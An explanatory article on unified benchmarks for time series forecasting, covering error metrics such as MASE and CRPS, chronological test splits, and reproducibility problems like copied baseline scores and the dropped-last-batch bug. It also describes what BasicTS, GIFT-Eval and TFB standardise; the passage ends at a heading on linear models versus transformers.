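# Unified benchmarks for time series forecasting: what BasicTS, GIFT-Eval and similar frameworks make comparable, and what they leave out

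## What does a forecasting benchmark compare, and how is a forecast scored?

Time series forecasting estimates a quantity's future values from its past ones, for example tomorrow's hourly electricity demand from the last few weeks of demand, or next year's sales from ten years of monthly sales. Statisticians have had methods for this for decades, and machine learning researchers now often publish new neural networks for it. A forecasting benchmark is a collection of datasets with rules for testing models on them. A unified benchmark also supplies the code. It fixes the data, the cutoff date between past and future, and the error formula, and it runs every model through the same steps, so that differences in score come from the models and not from each research group's own scripts. BasicTS does this mainly for neural networks trained on each dataset. GIFT-Eval compares classical statistical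 methods, networks trained on each dataset and large pretrained networks in one table.

### The forecasting problem

Take a series of values $y_1, \dots, y_T$ at regular intervals, with $T$ the last known time step (the cut-off, or forecast origin). A model receives the most recent $L$ values, called the look-back window or context, and has to produce the next $H$ values, where $H$ is the horizon:

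$$(y_{T-L+1}, \dots, y_T) \;\longmapsto\; (\hat y_{T+1}, \dots, \hat y_{T+H})$$

With hourly data, $L = 336$ and $H = 24$ mean that the model receives two weeks of data and forecasts the next day. The horizon affects which information is useful as well as how difficult the problem is. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that the last few values matter most one step ahead, but may be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where the forecast depends mostly on trend and seasonality. Model rankings can easily change with the horizon.

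A univariate series records one variable over time, while a multivariate series records several over the same time steps, such as the 21 weather readings in one widely used dataset. Some networks read all the variables jointly, but many apply one shared function to each variable separately, so a good score on a multivariate dataset doesn't show that a model uses the relationships between variables.

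A forecaster may also have covariates, which are other series or fixed attributes that help the forecast. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that began at Amazon, distinguishes static covariates, such as a shop's location, from those that change over time. It further divides the changing ones into those known only for the past, such as measured rainfall, and those whose future values are known, such as a planned promotion.

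A point forecast gives a single number for each time step, while a probabilistic forecast describes the whole range of possible outcomes. Benchmarks usually represent that range as a set of quantiles. The outcome should stay below the 0.9 quantile nine times in ten, so this value is useful to a shop that loses more by running out of stock than by overstocking.

The unit that a benchmark scores is a task, which is one dataset at one sampling frequency with one forecast horizon. The same data can yield several tasks. GIFT-Eval, for example, has 97 tasks from 23 datasets.

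### What each kind of model needs before it can forecast

A statistical model must be fitted separately to each series. ARIMA predicts a value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors, usually after replacing the series with its step-to-step changes. Exponential smoothing (ETS) keeps running estimates of level, trend and season that give more weight to newer observations, and Theta is a closely related method. These methods have few parameters and can work with a short history, but a fit to one series doesn't help forecast the next. GIFT-Eval contains 48,000 series with a horizon of 18 steps, so forecasting them with a statistical model takes 48,000 separate fits.

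A trained deep model, such as DeepAR, PatchTST or DLinear, needs a separate training run for each dataset. The developer trains one network on the past of all the series together, uses a later stretch of data (the validation set) to choose its settings and decide when to stop training, and then tests it. These models can be small. A plain linear map from 720 past values to 720 future ones has 519,120 parameters. In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) counted 925 parameters in the code of SparseTSF, which also maps 720 values to 720 but reuses one small map for every hour of the day.

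The developer of a foundation model pretrains a network once on a very large mixture of series and publishes the weights, and users apply it to their own data without further training. Forecasting a dataset without having trained on any part of it is called zero-shot forecasting. Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai work this way. As an example of the scale of pretraining data, *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) offers a collection of 4.5 million series and 230 billion data points alongside its test data.

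The simplest baselines need no training. The naive forecast repeats the last value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, $\hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m}$, where $m$ is the length of the season (24 for hourly data with a daily cycle). Beyond one season, it keeps repeating the last known cycle. These baselines can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, the naive forecast is the best in theory, and any model that appears to beat it has been lucky. Hewamalage and colleagues note that stock prices and wind speed are close to random walks.

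### Splitting the past from the future

A benchmark has to test models on data withheld from them. For time series, the data must be split chronologically, with the earliest part used for training, a later part for validation and the latest for testing. In image classification, by contrast, test examples are usually chosen at random.

A random split trains the model on events that come after the ones it has to predict. If the values for 11:00 and 13:00 on a Tuesday are in the training set and the value for 12:00 is in the test set, the model only has to fill a gap between two neighbours, which is much easier than the forecasting it will be used for. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches a model before its test. Leakage is less visible when the whole series is smoothed or normalised before it is split, which carries information about the future into the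 training set. A "one-day-ahead" model also has leakage if its inputs include totals for the whole of today, because those aren't known until midnight.

The rule against shuffling has one exception. Bergmeir and colleagues showed in 2018 that random cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict only from a fixed number of past values, provided that the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time) and the model's errors show no pattern. This is useful for short series, where data are scarce. A general benchmark can't rely on this result, because its data include trends and sudden breaks, and because ETS and recurrent networks process a series in order and handle gaps poorly.

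Even with a chronological split, a single cut-off date gives weak evidence of a model's accuracy. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a level shift just after the cut-off can make a poor model look better than a more appropriate one. Errors from a test period that covers Christmas are also a poor guide to how well a model forecasts sales in March. Rolling evaluation addresses these problems by forecasting from one cut-off, moving the cut-off forward, forecasting again, and averaging the errors.

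The common long-horizon tests move the cut-off one step at a time, while GIFT-Eval moves it by a whole horizon so that the test windows never overlap. With a test period of 100 steps and a horizon of 24, the first method gives 77 windows and the second gives 4, though the 77 share most of their data and are worth far fewer than 77 independent tests. Shchur and colleagues use fewer windows the more series a dataset has: a single window above 2,000 series, at most 10 windows for 10 to 2,000 series, and at most 20 for smaller datasets. This saves computing time, and averaging over thousands of series evens out the quirks of individual ones, but not the effect of an event that affects them all in the same week, such as a public holiday.

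When the cut-off moves, new data become available. Forecasters usually refit ARIMA and ETS models each time. Neural networks usually keep their weights and receive the newer values as input, because retraining at every step would take too much computation.

### Scoring a point forecast

The simplest measures average the $n$ errors, either as absolute values or as squares:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t |y_t - \hat y_t| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2$$

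The best forecast depends on whether it is scored by mean squared error (MSE) or mean absolute error (MAE). The mean of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. If a spare part sells on three days in ten, its median daily sales are zero, so forecasting zero every day gives the best possible expected MAE but is useless to whoever orders the stock. MSE avoids this problem, but a single outlier can dominate it.

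The bigger problem is that both measures depend on the units of the data. If a benchmark averages them over series of different scales, the series with the largest values largely determine the result. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, describe a re-examination of the first M competition, a forecasting contest with 1001 series. Five of those series dominated the ranking by root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE).

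The long-horizon benchmarks handle differences in scale by subtracting each variable's training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. They report MSE and MAE on these standardised values. An MSE of 0.4 is then 40% of the variable's training variance, and a model that always predicted the training mean would have an MSE of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. Converting the errors back to the original units, such as megawatts, requires the standard deviation.

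Percentages are the intuitive alternative. The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the actual value:

$$\mathrm{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_t \left|\frac{y_t - \hat y_t}{y_t}\right|$$

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is undefined when an actual value is zero and can become very large when one is close to zero. It is also meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as degrees Celsius. On positive data it favours low forecasts, because a non-negative forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. Predicting zero throughout scores exactly 100%. The MAPE also does not reflect what matters in seasonal data, since missing a demand peak of 1,000 by 200 counts the same as missing a night-time trough of 50 by 10. Hewamalage and colleagues nonetheless report that papers at top conferences have used it on series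 with values between −1 and 1, apparently because the researchers thought it was a generic error measure for time series.

The weighted absolute percentage error repairs part of this by summing before it divides:

$$\mathrm{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_t |y_t - \hat y_t|}{\sum_t |y_t|}$$

Individual zeros now cause no problem unless all the values are zero. But if a benchmark pools the sums over many series, those with large values dominate the score again, as they do with the MAE. And if the level of a series drops halfway through the horizon, the denominator shrinks, so the same error gets a worse score than it would if the level had stayed constant.

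### MASE and the relative score

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, tried the measures then in use on three ordinary series: one from a forecasting competition, the monthly stock returns of Disney, and the sales of a lubricant. So many values came out infinite or undefined that only one measure was usable on all three, their own proposal, the mean absolute scaled error. It divides the model's error by the average error that a naive method made in the past. Benchmarks now mostly use the seasonal version:

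$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_t - \hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

Suppose the seasonal naive method has an average error of 10 units on the past data. In the test period, a model has an average error of 7 and seasonal naive has one of 12. The model's MASE is 7/10 = 0.7, and seasonal naive's is 12/10 = 1.2. The model's relative score is 0.7/1.2 = 0.58, so its error is 42% lower than the baseline's. For a single series, the 10 cancels out, so the relative score is just 7/12.

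A MASE below 1 means that the model's test error is smaller than seasonal naive's error on the training data, which may differ from seasonal naive's error in the test period. If the test period had been calm and seasonal naive had missed by only 5, the model's MASE would still be 0.7, but its relative score would be 1.4, meaning that its error was 40% larger than seasonal naive's over the same period.

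MASE can also become very large if a series hardly ever changed in the past, for instance because it consists mostly of zeros, since the denominator then approaches zero. Shchur and colleagues checked that this doesn't happen in their tasks. The denominator is also based on forecasts at most one season ahead. Forecasting several hundred steps ahead is harder, so a MASE well above 1 may be good at that horizon, and values from different horizons aren't comparable.

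The relative score fixes the mismatch, since both methods forecast the same horizon on the same dates, but it can't fix a bad baseline. On data without a real seasonal cycle, seasonal naive forecasts poorly, so every model looks impressive by comparison. Dividing the model's error by the baseline's at each time step also goes wrong whenever the baseline's error is zero or close to zero. Hyndman and Koehler point out that such ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance. It is much safer to average each method's errors over the period first and then divide.

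Averages of this kind don't capture the shape of a forecast. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the TIME benchmark, show a test window on which TimesFM 2.5 gets a favourable MASE of 0.662 but misses the spikes that are the series' most distinctive feature. People may forecast air quality or electricity demand solely to predict such spikes.

### Scoring a probabilistic forecast

To score a quantile forecast, a benchmark charges different prices for missing on either side. For quantile level $q$, forecast $\hat y$ and outcome $y$, the quantile loss (or pinball loss) is

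$$\rho_q(y, \hat y) = \begin{cases} 2q\,|y - \hat y| & \text{if the outcome is above the forecast} \\ 2(1-q)\,|y - \hat y| & \text{if it is below} \end{cases}$$

Take a forecast of 100 for the 0.9 quantile. An outcome of 120 costs 2 × 0.9 × 20 = 36, while an outcome of 80 costs 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4. Overshooting is cheap and undershooting expensive, and the two balance when the outcome falls below the forecast nine times in ten. At $q = 0.5$ the loss is simply the absolute error. (Some papers leave out the factor 2 here and put it in later.)

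The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends this to the whole distribution. For a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2 dx = \int_0^1 \rho_q\big(y, F^{-1}(q)\big)\, dq$$

The left-hand integral measures how far the forecast distribution is from a perfect one, which would jump from 0 to 1 at the true value. The right-hand integral is the average quantile loss over all levels. *CRPS Learning* (2021) relies on this identity because quantile losses are easier to handle than whole distributions. The CRPS is also strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the distribution they believe in. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS equals its absolute error, so point forecasts can be included in the same table, though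 they are at a disadvantage because they express no uncertainty.

In practice, benchmarks replace the integral with an average over nine quantiles, 0.1 to 0.9, which is fairly coarse. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) tests the approximation on a standard normal forecast with an outcome of 0, where the exact CRPS is about 0.234, and finds it very good with more than 20 quantiles. Nine quantiles give about 0.247 in the same case, nearly 6% too high. All models share most of that error, so it affects the scores more than the rankings. A more serious limitation is that the score leaves out everything beyond the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, so a model can be badly wrong about one-in-a-hundred events without scoring worse.

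The quantile losses are still in the units of the data, and the benchmarks remove those units differently. Aksu and colleagues divide the losses by the sum of the actual values, so their CRPS is a probabilistic counterpart of the WAPE and also gives more weight to large series. Shchur and colleagues divide them by the past error of the seasonal naive forecast, as in the MASE. The same forecasts can therefore rank differently on the two benchmarks even when both scores are computed correctly.

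### From the M competitions to GIFT-Eval

The first shared forecasting tests were competitions. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the first M competition in 1982, with the MAPE as its main measure, and the M3 competition followed in 2000. Deep learning papers came later and at first had no common test. Each typically used four to six datasets, and the selection differed between papers. Qiao and colleagues regard the M4 competition, with its large collection of univariate series, as the milestone that made it possible to evaluate neural networks properly. The M5 competition then used retail sales data.

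Two collections from 2021 shaped most of what came afterwards. The Monash archive gathered datasets from many domains for univariate forecasting. In the same year the paper on Informer, a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) for long sequences, popularised a handful of long multivariate series as a test of long horizons, typically 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. These sets are small and easy to use, and they quickly became the most common test in the field. Ait Yahia and colleagues give their sizes and their usual splits into training, validation and test data:

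| Dataset | Variables | Interval | Time steps | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 (electricity transformers) | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 6:2:2 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 (electricity transformers) | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 6:2:2 |
| Weather | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 7:1:2 |
| Electricity | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 7:1:2 |
| Traffic | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 7:1:2 |
| Exchange (currency rates) | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 | 7:1:2 |

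Exchange has no stable cycle, but all the other datasets have a daily one, so forecasting 720 steps of the hourly datasets mostly means repeating a day thirty times with the right adjustments.

From 2022 onwards, researchers built frameworks around such data, first BasicTS and then TFB and ProbTS. For foundation models, they built GIFT-Eval in 2024 and fev-bench in 2025. These frameworks widened the range of datasets and organized the code, but they mostly reused data that others had released, much of it from the Monash archive and the long-horizon sets. TIME, from 2026, is an attempt to avoid this reuse, with 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used.

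## Why did the same model get different scores in different papers?

Researchers who propose a new network compare it with older ones. They either copy the older models' errors from earlier papers or run the old code themselves, and both can go wrong. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, collected the errors that highly cited papers had published for two popular baselines, Graph WaveNet (2019) and DCRNN (2018). Both are graph neural networks, which forecast the traffic at a road sensor from its own readings and those of connected sensors. All the papers used the same datasets, PEMS04 and PEMS08, which contain traffic counts at five-minute intervals, and all forecast the next 12 steps from the last 12. Shao and colleagues then reran both models in BasicTS+, their extended version of BasicTS. The mean absolute errors were:

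| Model | Who reported the error | PEMS04 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | one paper | 28.15 | 20.30 |
| | five papers | 25.45 | 19.13 |
| | two papers | 24.89 | 18.28 |
| | one paper | 19.36 | 15.07 |
| | BasicTS+ rerun | 18.80 | 14.67 |
| DCRNN | five papers | 24.70 | 17.86 |
| | one paper | 24.63 | 17.46 |
| | one paper | 23.65 | 18.22 |
| | three papers | 21.22 | 16.82 |
| | BasicTS+ rerun | 19.66 | 15.23 |

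On PEMS04, the rerun error is 33% below the worst published figure for Graph WaveNet and 20% below the worst for DCRNN. The ranking of the two models also differs between papers. In five of them, DCRNN has a slightly lower error (24.70 against 25.45), while in another, Graph WaveNet has a much lower error (19.36 against 23.65).

Those five papers agree to the last digit for both models, on three error measures. Separate training runs would hardly ever agree that closely, so most of the five probably copied the figures. A 2022 paper by Choi and colleagues seems to have combined two sources, since its Graph WaveNet errors match those of one earlier paper and its DCRNN errors match those of two others. Copying keeps a poor run in circulation for years and makes new models look good. The 2020 paper that introduced StemGNN is one of the five that list Graph WaveNet's error as 25.45. In the rerun,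 StemGNN's error is 22.98, which is well below that figure but well above Graph WaveNet's 18.80.

The rerun could be the outlier. Shao and colleagues tuned each model by grid search until it did at least as well as in its original paper, so some of the gap probably comes from tuning. But they had no obvious motive to flatter these two models, because they have also published competing ones. Researchers promoting a new model have less reason to get good scores from its rivals. Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues (2023), in *TSPP*, a benchmarking tool from NVIDIA, point out that authors have little incentive to reproduce other people's results well in their own set-up.

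Both models have public code, so Shao and colleagues looked for the causes in the code around the models. They found several, but the table can't show how much each contributes because the papers differ in more than one way.

### Scaling and other preprocessing

Neural networks train better on inputs of similar size, so the code rescales the data first. Most papers use z-scores, the same standardisation that the long-horizon benchmarks apply. Others use min-max normalisation, which maps the smallest training value to 0 and the largest to 1:

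$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Min-max normalisation depends on the two most extreme values. If a sensor normally counts up to 400 vehicles and one faulty reading is 4,000, all the normal counts are scaled to between 0 and 0.1. Shao and colleagues find that z-scores generally give better forecasts. However, the paper they cite for min-max normalisation reports a Graph WaveNet error of 19.36, the closest to the rerun, so scaling is unlikely to explain errors of 25 or 28.

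Other kinds of preprocessing can matter much more. Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, ran 11 models on about 29,000 series from the M4 competition with 16 preprocessing pipelines, one for each combination of four optional steps: a Box-Cox transformation, which evens out the variance; seasonal differencing, which replaces each value with its change since one season earlier; ordinary differencing, which uses the change since the previous step; and z-scores. With no preprocessing, or with z-scores alone, the best models were those with a suitable transformation built in, such as ARIMA, which does its own differencing, and PatchTST, which normalises each input window. Linear regression, XGBoost (a method based on decision trees) and Informer improved substantially when the data were differenced first.

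With the best pipeline for each series, errors fell by roughly 27% to 87%, depending on the model. But a forecaster wouldn't know the best pipeline in advance, and a bad choice can make errors much larger. When Padilha and colleagues applied the first three steps to every series, the errors of several models grew enormously, because many of the series have no season to remove and the extra differencing amplified their noise. BasicTS+, TFB and GIFT-Eval all limit their shared preprocessing to scaling. This treats every model alike, but it favours those that do the other preprocessing steps internally.

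### Training settings

When a traffic sensor breaks down, the data may contain a zero instead of a count. Most of the code that Shao and colleagues examined trains with a masked loss, which leaves such abnormal values out of the average. Without the mask, training also fits the network to these values, which can worsen its forecasts of normal traffic. The two papers that Shao and colleagues list as using no mask in training report Graph WaveNet errors of 24.89 and 28.15 on PEMS04. These errors fit the explanation, but they're weak evidence because other settings differed too. Masking can also apply to the test, where it changes which values count towards the score without changing the model.

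Gradient clipping and curriculum learning are optional training techniques. Gradient clipping limits the size of each update to the network's weights, so that a few unusual examples can't destabilize training. Curriculum learning starts the network on easy forecasts, typically the first step or two of the horizon, and gradually adds later steps. If researchers use these techniques for their own model but not for the baselines, some of the apparent gain from a new architecture comes from better training.

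Even with identical settings, two training runs give different results because the initial weights are random. Baczek and colleagues warn that changing the random seed alone can produce a difference that looks statistically significant. They recommend training several copies of each tuned model, comparing the models' average errors, and judging any difference against the spread between copies.

### How the code averages errors

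A metric such as MAE can be coded in different ways. Test programs process the windows in batches, and some compute the metric for each batch and then average the results. This gives the correct MAE only if every batch contains the same number of valid values. Suppose one batch has 90 valid readings and an MAE of 10, and another has 10 valid readings, because of a sensor failure, and an MAE of 30. The MAE over all 100 readings is 12, but the average of the two batches is 20.

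Averaging the root mean squared error over batches can give the wrong result even when the batches are equal in size. If two equal batches have mean squared errors of 1 and 9, the correct result is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, but the average of the two roots is 2. With equal batches, this average is never too high, so when it is wrong, it makes the model look better than it is.

When Shao and colleagues mention mini-batch averaging, they cite *Discrete Graph Structure Learning for Forecasting Multiple Time Series* (2021), the paper that introduced a graph network called GTS. On METR-LA, a dataset of traffic speeds, the published MAE for GTS is 2.99 at 60 minutes ahead and lower at 15 and 30 minutes. In the rerun, its average over the whole hour is 3.13, higher than any of these published errors. GTS is also well ahead of DCRNN at 60 minutes in its own paper (2.99 against 3.60), but slightly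 behind it on the rerun's average (3.13 against 3.03). Batch averaging may be part of the reason, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of the other differences.

### Normalised or original units

The standardised errors in papers on long-horizon forecasting look small. On ETTh1, with a horizon of 336 hours, PatchTST has a normalised MAE of 0.426. Shao and colleagues converted the same forecasts back to the original units and found a WAPE of 34.49%, meaning that the absolute errors add up to about a third of the total of the absolute actual values.

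The choice of units can also change the ranking:

| Model on ETTh1 | Normalised MAE | MAE in original units | WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoformer | 0.483 | 1.74 | 37.61% |
| FEDformer | 0.460 | 1.71 | 36.89% |
| Crossformer | 0.456 | 1.83 | 39.44% |
| PatchTST | 0.426 | 1.60 | 34.49% |

Crossformer ranks second on normalised data and last in original units. Standardising gives all seven variables of ETTh1 a similar weight, whereas in original units the variables with the largest swings count most. For example, two variables might have standard deviations of 10 and 1. If model A has normalised errors of 0.5 and 0.3, and model B has 0.4 and 0.6, A has the lower average (0.4 against 0.5). In original units, A's errors are 5 and 0.3 and B's are 4 and 0.6, so B has the lower average (2.3 against 2.65). Both rankings are valid, but a table that mixes the two kinds of error can't be used to rank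 models.

### Look-back windows of different lengths

Papers often compare models that received different amounts of history. *SparseTSF* (2024), for example, gives its own model 720 past steps but runs each baseline with the input length from that baseline's official code, which isn't always 720.

Changing the look-back window can affect a score more than changing the model. Ait Yahia and colleagues, who audited sixteen official code repositories for their November 2026 survey, averaged the released results of CycleNet-Linear, a linear model with a learned cycle. On the Traffic dataset, its MSE falls from 0.486 with a look-back window of 96 hours to 0.406 with 720. In a comparison of six other models, all with 720 hours, the best and worst MSEs on Traffic were only 0.032 apart. Traffic has a weekly cycle of 168 hours, which a 96-hour window is too short to cover. More history doesn't always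 help, though. On ETTh1, CycleNet-Linear's MSE is lower with 336 hours (0.416) than with 96 (0.433) or 720 (0.430).

Giving every model the same window favors some models over others, whatever the length. Abdelmalak, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, found that an untuned window can reverse rankings, particularly between models that process each variable separately and those that process them jointly. They want researchers to tune the length for each task. Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend reporting results at both a common length and each model's best length out of 96, 336 and 720. The tuned result is more useful to someone choosing a model, provided that the researchers pick the length on the validation data, since picking it by test error would leak test data into the tuning.

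### The dropped last batch

One cause is a setting in the data loader, the part of the program that groups windows into batches. If the number of windows isn't a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete, and `drop_last=True` makes the loader discard it. This does little harm in training, because the loader shuffles the windows and leaves out different ones in each pass. In testing, the windows stay in chronological order, so the discarded ones always come from the end of the test period.

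Suppose a test set has 1,000 windows and the code discards the last batch if it is incomplete. A batch size of 64 gives 15 full batches, or 960 windows, and leaves out 40. A batch size of 512 gives one full batch and leaves out 488, while a batch size of 500 leaves out none. The score therefore depends on batch size, which should affect only speed and memory use.

The bug came from the code for Informer, which many later projects reused. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, measured its effect on ETTh2. The test period has 2,880 hours, which gives 2,545 windows at a horizon of 336. These are the errors they found with the setting switched on, next to the number of windows that each batch size leaves out at that horizon:

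| Batch size | Windows left out | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

PatchTST's error falls by 17% even though its forecasts don't improve. The end of this test period must be unusually hard to predict. If the errors come from the 336-step test and only the test batch size changed, the 113 windows that a batch size of 128 leaves out have an average error of about 1.4, more than three times PatchTST's average over the full test. The same bug would make models look worse on a dataset whose final stretch is easy to predict.

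Qiu and colleagues call it inappropriate to discard these windows unless all methods do the same. But a shared batch size only gives every model the same incomplete test, which can still rank them in the wrong order. In their results, FEDformer's error falls by only 9% over the same range of batch sizes, so it beats PatchTST when both use a batch size of 32 but loses to it when both use 64 or more. TFB keeps these windows in the test set.

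The problem affected well-known models. *PSformer* (2024) lists PatchTST, PDF and Time-LLM among those whose test code dropped the last batch. *SparseTSF* took its baseline errors from another paper and used a batch size of 256 for small datasets, which would leave out 241 of the 2,545 windows in the ETTh2 example. An appendix now gives results from after the fix, but some of the paper's other tables still come from the old test. Later papers such as *LightGTS* (2025) explicitly turn the setting off for all baselines.

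Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the test loaders in the sixteen repositories in September 2026. Nine score every window. A tenth, S-Mamba, is set to drop the last incomplete batch but tests with a batch size of 1, so it loses nothing. The other six still drop that batch by default: RLinear, whose code dates from before the bug became known, and FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. The sample is a selection of efficient models, so it doesn't show how common the bug is across the field.

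xPatch acknowledges the problem but keeps the setting so that its results match the published baselines, and it links to separate results without the setting. The bug has lasted so long partly because anyone who fixes it and then compares a new model with old published errors puts that model at a disadvantage on datasets like ETTh2. Rerunning all the models through the same loader, as BasicTS and TFB do, removes that reason to keep the bug.

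## What does BasicTS hold fixed, and what did it find?

Researchers at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing develop BasicTS, which began in February 2022 as a tool for comparing traffic-forecasting networks. Shao and colleagues rebuilt it as BasicTS+ to handle long-horizon forecasting as well. It covers more than 45 models and 20 datasets, and their paper gives results for 25 models on 14 datasets.

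### One model's path through the pipeline

FEDformer, a transformer from 2022, works largely on the frequencies in a series instead of its individual time steps. Suppose it has to forecast the next 28 hours (336 five-minute steps) of PEMS04, which contains two months of traffic counts from 307 road sensors.

The shared data loader standardises the counts with z-scores, attaches the time of day and the day of the week to every reading, and cuts the data into windows. With a look-back window of 720 steps, each input is a block of 720 time steps by 307 sensors by three numbers. The standard model interface requires every model to accept this kind of block and return 336 forecasts for each of the 307 sensors. It doesn't fix how a model computes the forecasts, and a model may ignore part of the input. For instance, DLinear uses only the past counts, while FEDformer also uses the time of day and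 the day of the week.

The shared runner controls training, validation and testing. By default it trains with the masked MAE, and researchers can switch on gradient clipping or curriculum learning in a configuration file. The shared evaluator then converts the forecasts back to vehicle counts and computes all the error measures with the same code.

BasicTS+ trains models with MAE by default, while papers on long-horizon forecasting usually train with MSE, which favours different forecasts. FEDformer in BasicTS+ therefore differs slightly from the model its designers trained, although the models it is compared with are trained with the same loss.

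Other settings can vary. Shao and colleagues take the architecture settings, such as the number and width of the layers, from each model's authors. They use grid search only for training settings such as learning rate and batch size, and tune these separately for each dataset. For long horizons, they try look-back windows of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps and report the best result, but in the 12-step traffic tests they give every model the same window.

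The search has to bring each model at least up to its originally published score. This is a sensible minimum, but it only works where such a score exists. FEDformer's designers didn't test it on PEMS04, so nothing guarantees that it was tuned well enough there. Shao and colleagues also don't say whether they used validation data to pick the best of the four windows. If they used test error, all the long-horizon scores are slightly too good.

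### What a model zoo gains and risks

BasicTS's collection of models makes it easy to run a model on data that its designers didn't choose. In some of the results, newer or more complex models do only slightly better than older or simpler ones, or do worse. D2STGNN, a complex graph network from 2022, has an MAE of 2.88 on the METR-LA traffic speeds, only 5% below the 3.03 of Graph WaveNet from 2019. On PEMS04, STID, a plain feed-forward network that learns a separate label for each sensor, scores 18.35, while the best two models, D2STGNN and STEP, score 18.32. One pass through the training data takes 3.5 seconds for STID, 125 for D2STGNN and 746 for STEP. Shao and his colleagues designed all three, so favouritism can't explain the difference in training time. On the M4 competition data, N-BEATS, a general-purpose network from 2019, has a MASE of 1.55 and beats both STID (1.60) and PatchTST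 (1.66), which do well on the data they were designed for.

A rewritten model may differ from the original. BasicTS's change log, *Releases*, records fixes to Autoformer, Crossformer, Informer and LightTS in November 2025, and to "numerous problems in models" a month later. The rewrite for version 1.0 may have introduced many of these bugs, long after Shao and colleagues ran their experiments. But version 1.0 also fixed an error in how training and evaluation metrics were calculated, and the log doesn't record whether this error affected any published scores.

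The way BasicTS adds models increases this risk. In the contribution guidelines of *BasicTS baselines upgrade schedule*, yisongfu, one of the developers, asks contributors to replace a model's original components with the library's shared ones where possible. This shortens the code and means that one repair fixes every model that uses the component. However, a mistake in a shared component also affects all of those models, and the replacement can remove small peculiarities of the original model.

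Counting parameters is an easy way to check for such changes. When Ait Yahia and colleagues built models from the official code with the released settings, the counts matched the published ones exactly wherever the settings were known, including 41 and 145 parameters for two small versions of SparseTSF. However, a matching count doesn't prove that the computation is right.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TSFLab*, used AI coding agents to help build a much larger collection of 323 models, and they check more. A separate review agent compares each rewritten model with its paper and official code to find problems such as hidden interactions between variables that the model should process separately. When the developers move a common block into a shared component, automated tests compare the outputs and gradients before and after the move. Verification accounts for 28% of the tokens (pieces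 of text) that the agents process when adding a model, while writing the model code accounts for 9%.

Shen and colleagues also had agents reproduce four recent papers that had no official code, with three attempts at each. All 12 attempts passed review, but only 73% of the 96 planned results came within 10% of the published MSE, so an implementation can look faithful and still give different numbers. When the researchers removed the shared code for running experiments, only 5 of 12 attempts passed. The agents then made mistakes that people often make, such as tuning on test scores and averaging errors over batches, which is good evidence for having a shared runner and evaluator.

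Model zoos are also hard to keep up to date. The Time-Series-Library, one of the most popular, grew from 18 to 41 methods while researchers published more than 1,200 new forecasting papers. In April 2026, its maintainers announced that they had stopped maintaining it.

### Pretrained models in the current release

The package page for BasicTS 1.1.0, released in December 2025, lists statistical models such as ARIMA and ETS, decision-tree methods, and dozens of neural networks. It also lists three foundation models: Time-MoE, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai, although Moirai is supported only for forecasting, not for training. Researchers can pretrain foundation models on BLAST, a collection of 20 million series with 4,096 steps each.

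However, yisongfu's schedule lists all three among 25 models that still had to be moved from version 0.5.8 to version 1.0. The change log up to release 1.1.0 lists upgrades to some of the 25, including Koopa and StemGNN, but not to these three. Anyone who wants to run them in BasicTS probably needs the old version. The same is true of FEDformer, so repeating the full experiment below probably requires the old version too.

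The BasicTS team, GestaltCog, has also published its own foundation model, *Zeus*, which loads through the new version. According to its model page, Zeus has about 0.1 billion parameters and leads the public models on GIFT-Eval, among other tests. The team thus used another group's benchmark to compare Zeus with other pretrained models.

### Linear models against transformers

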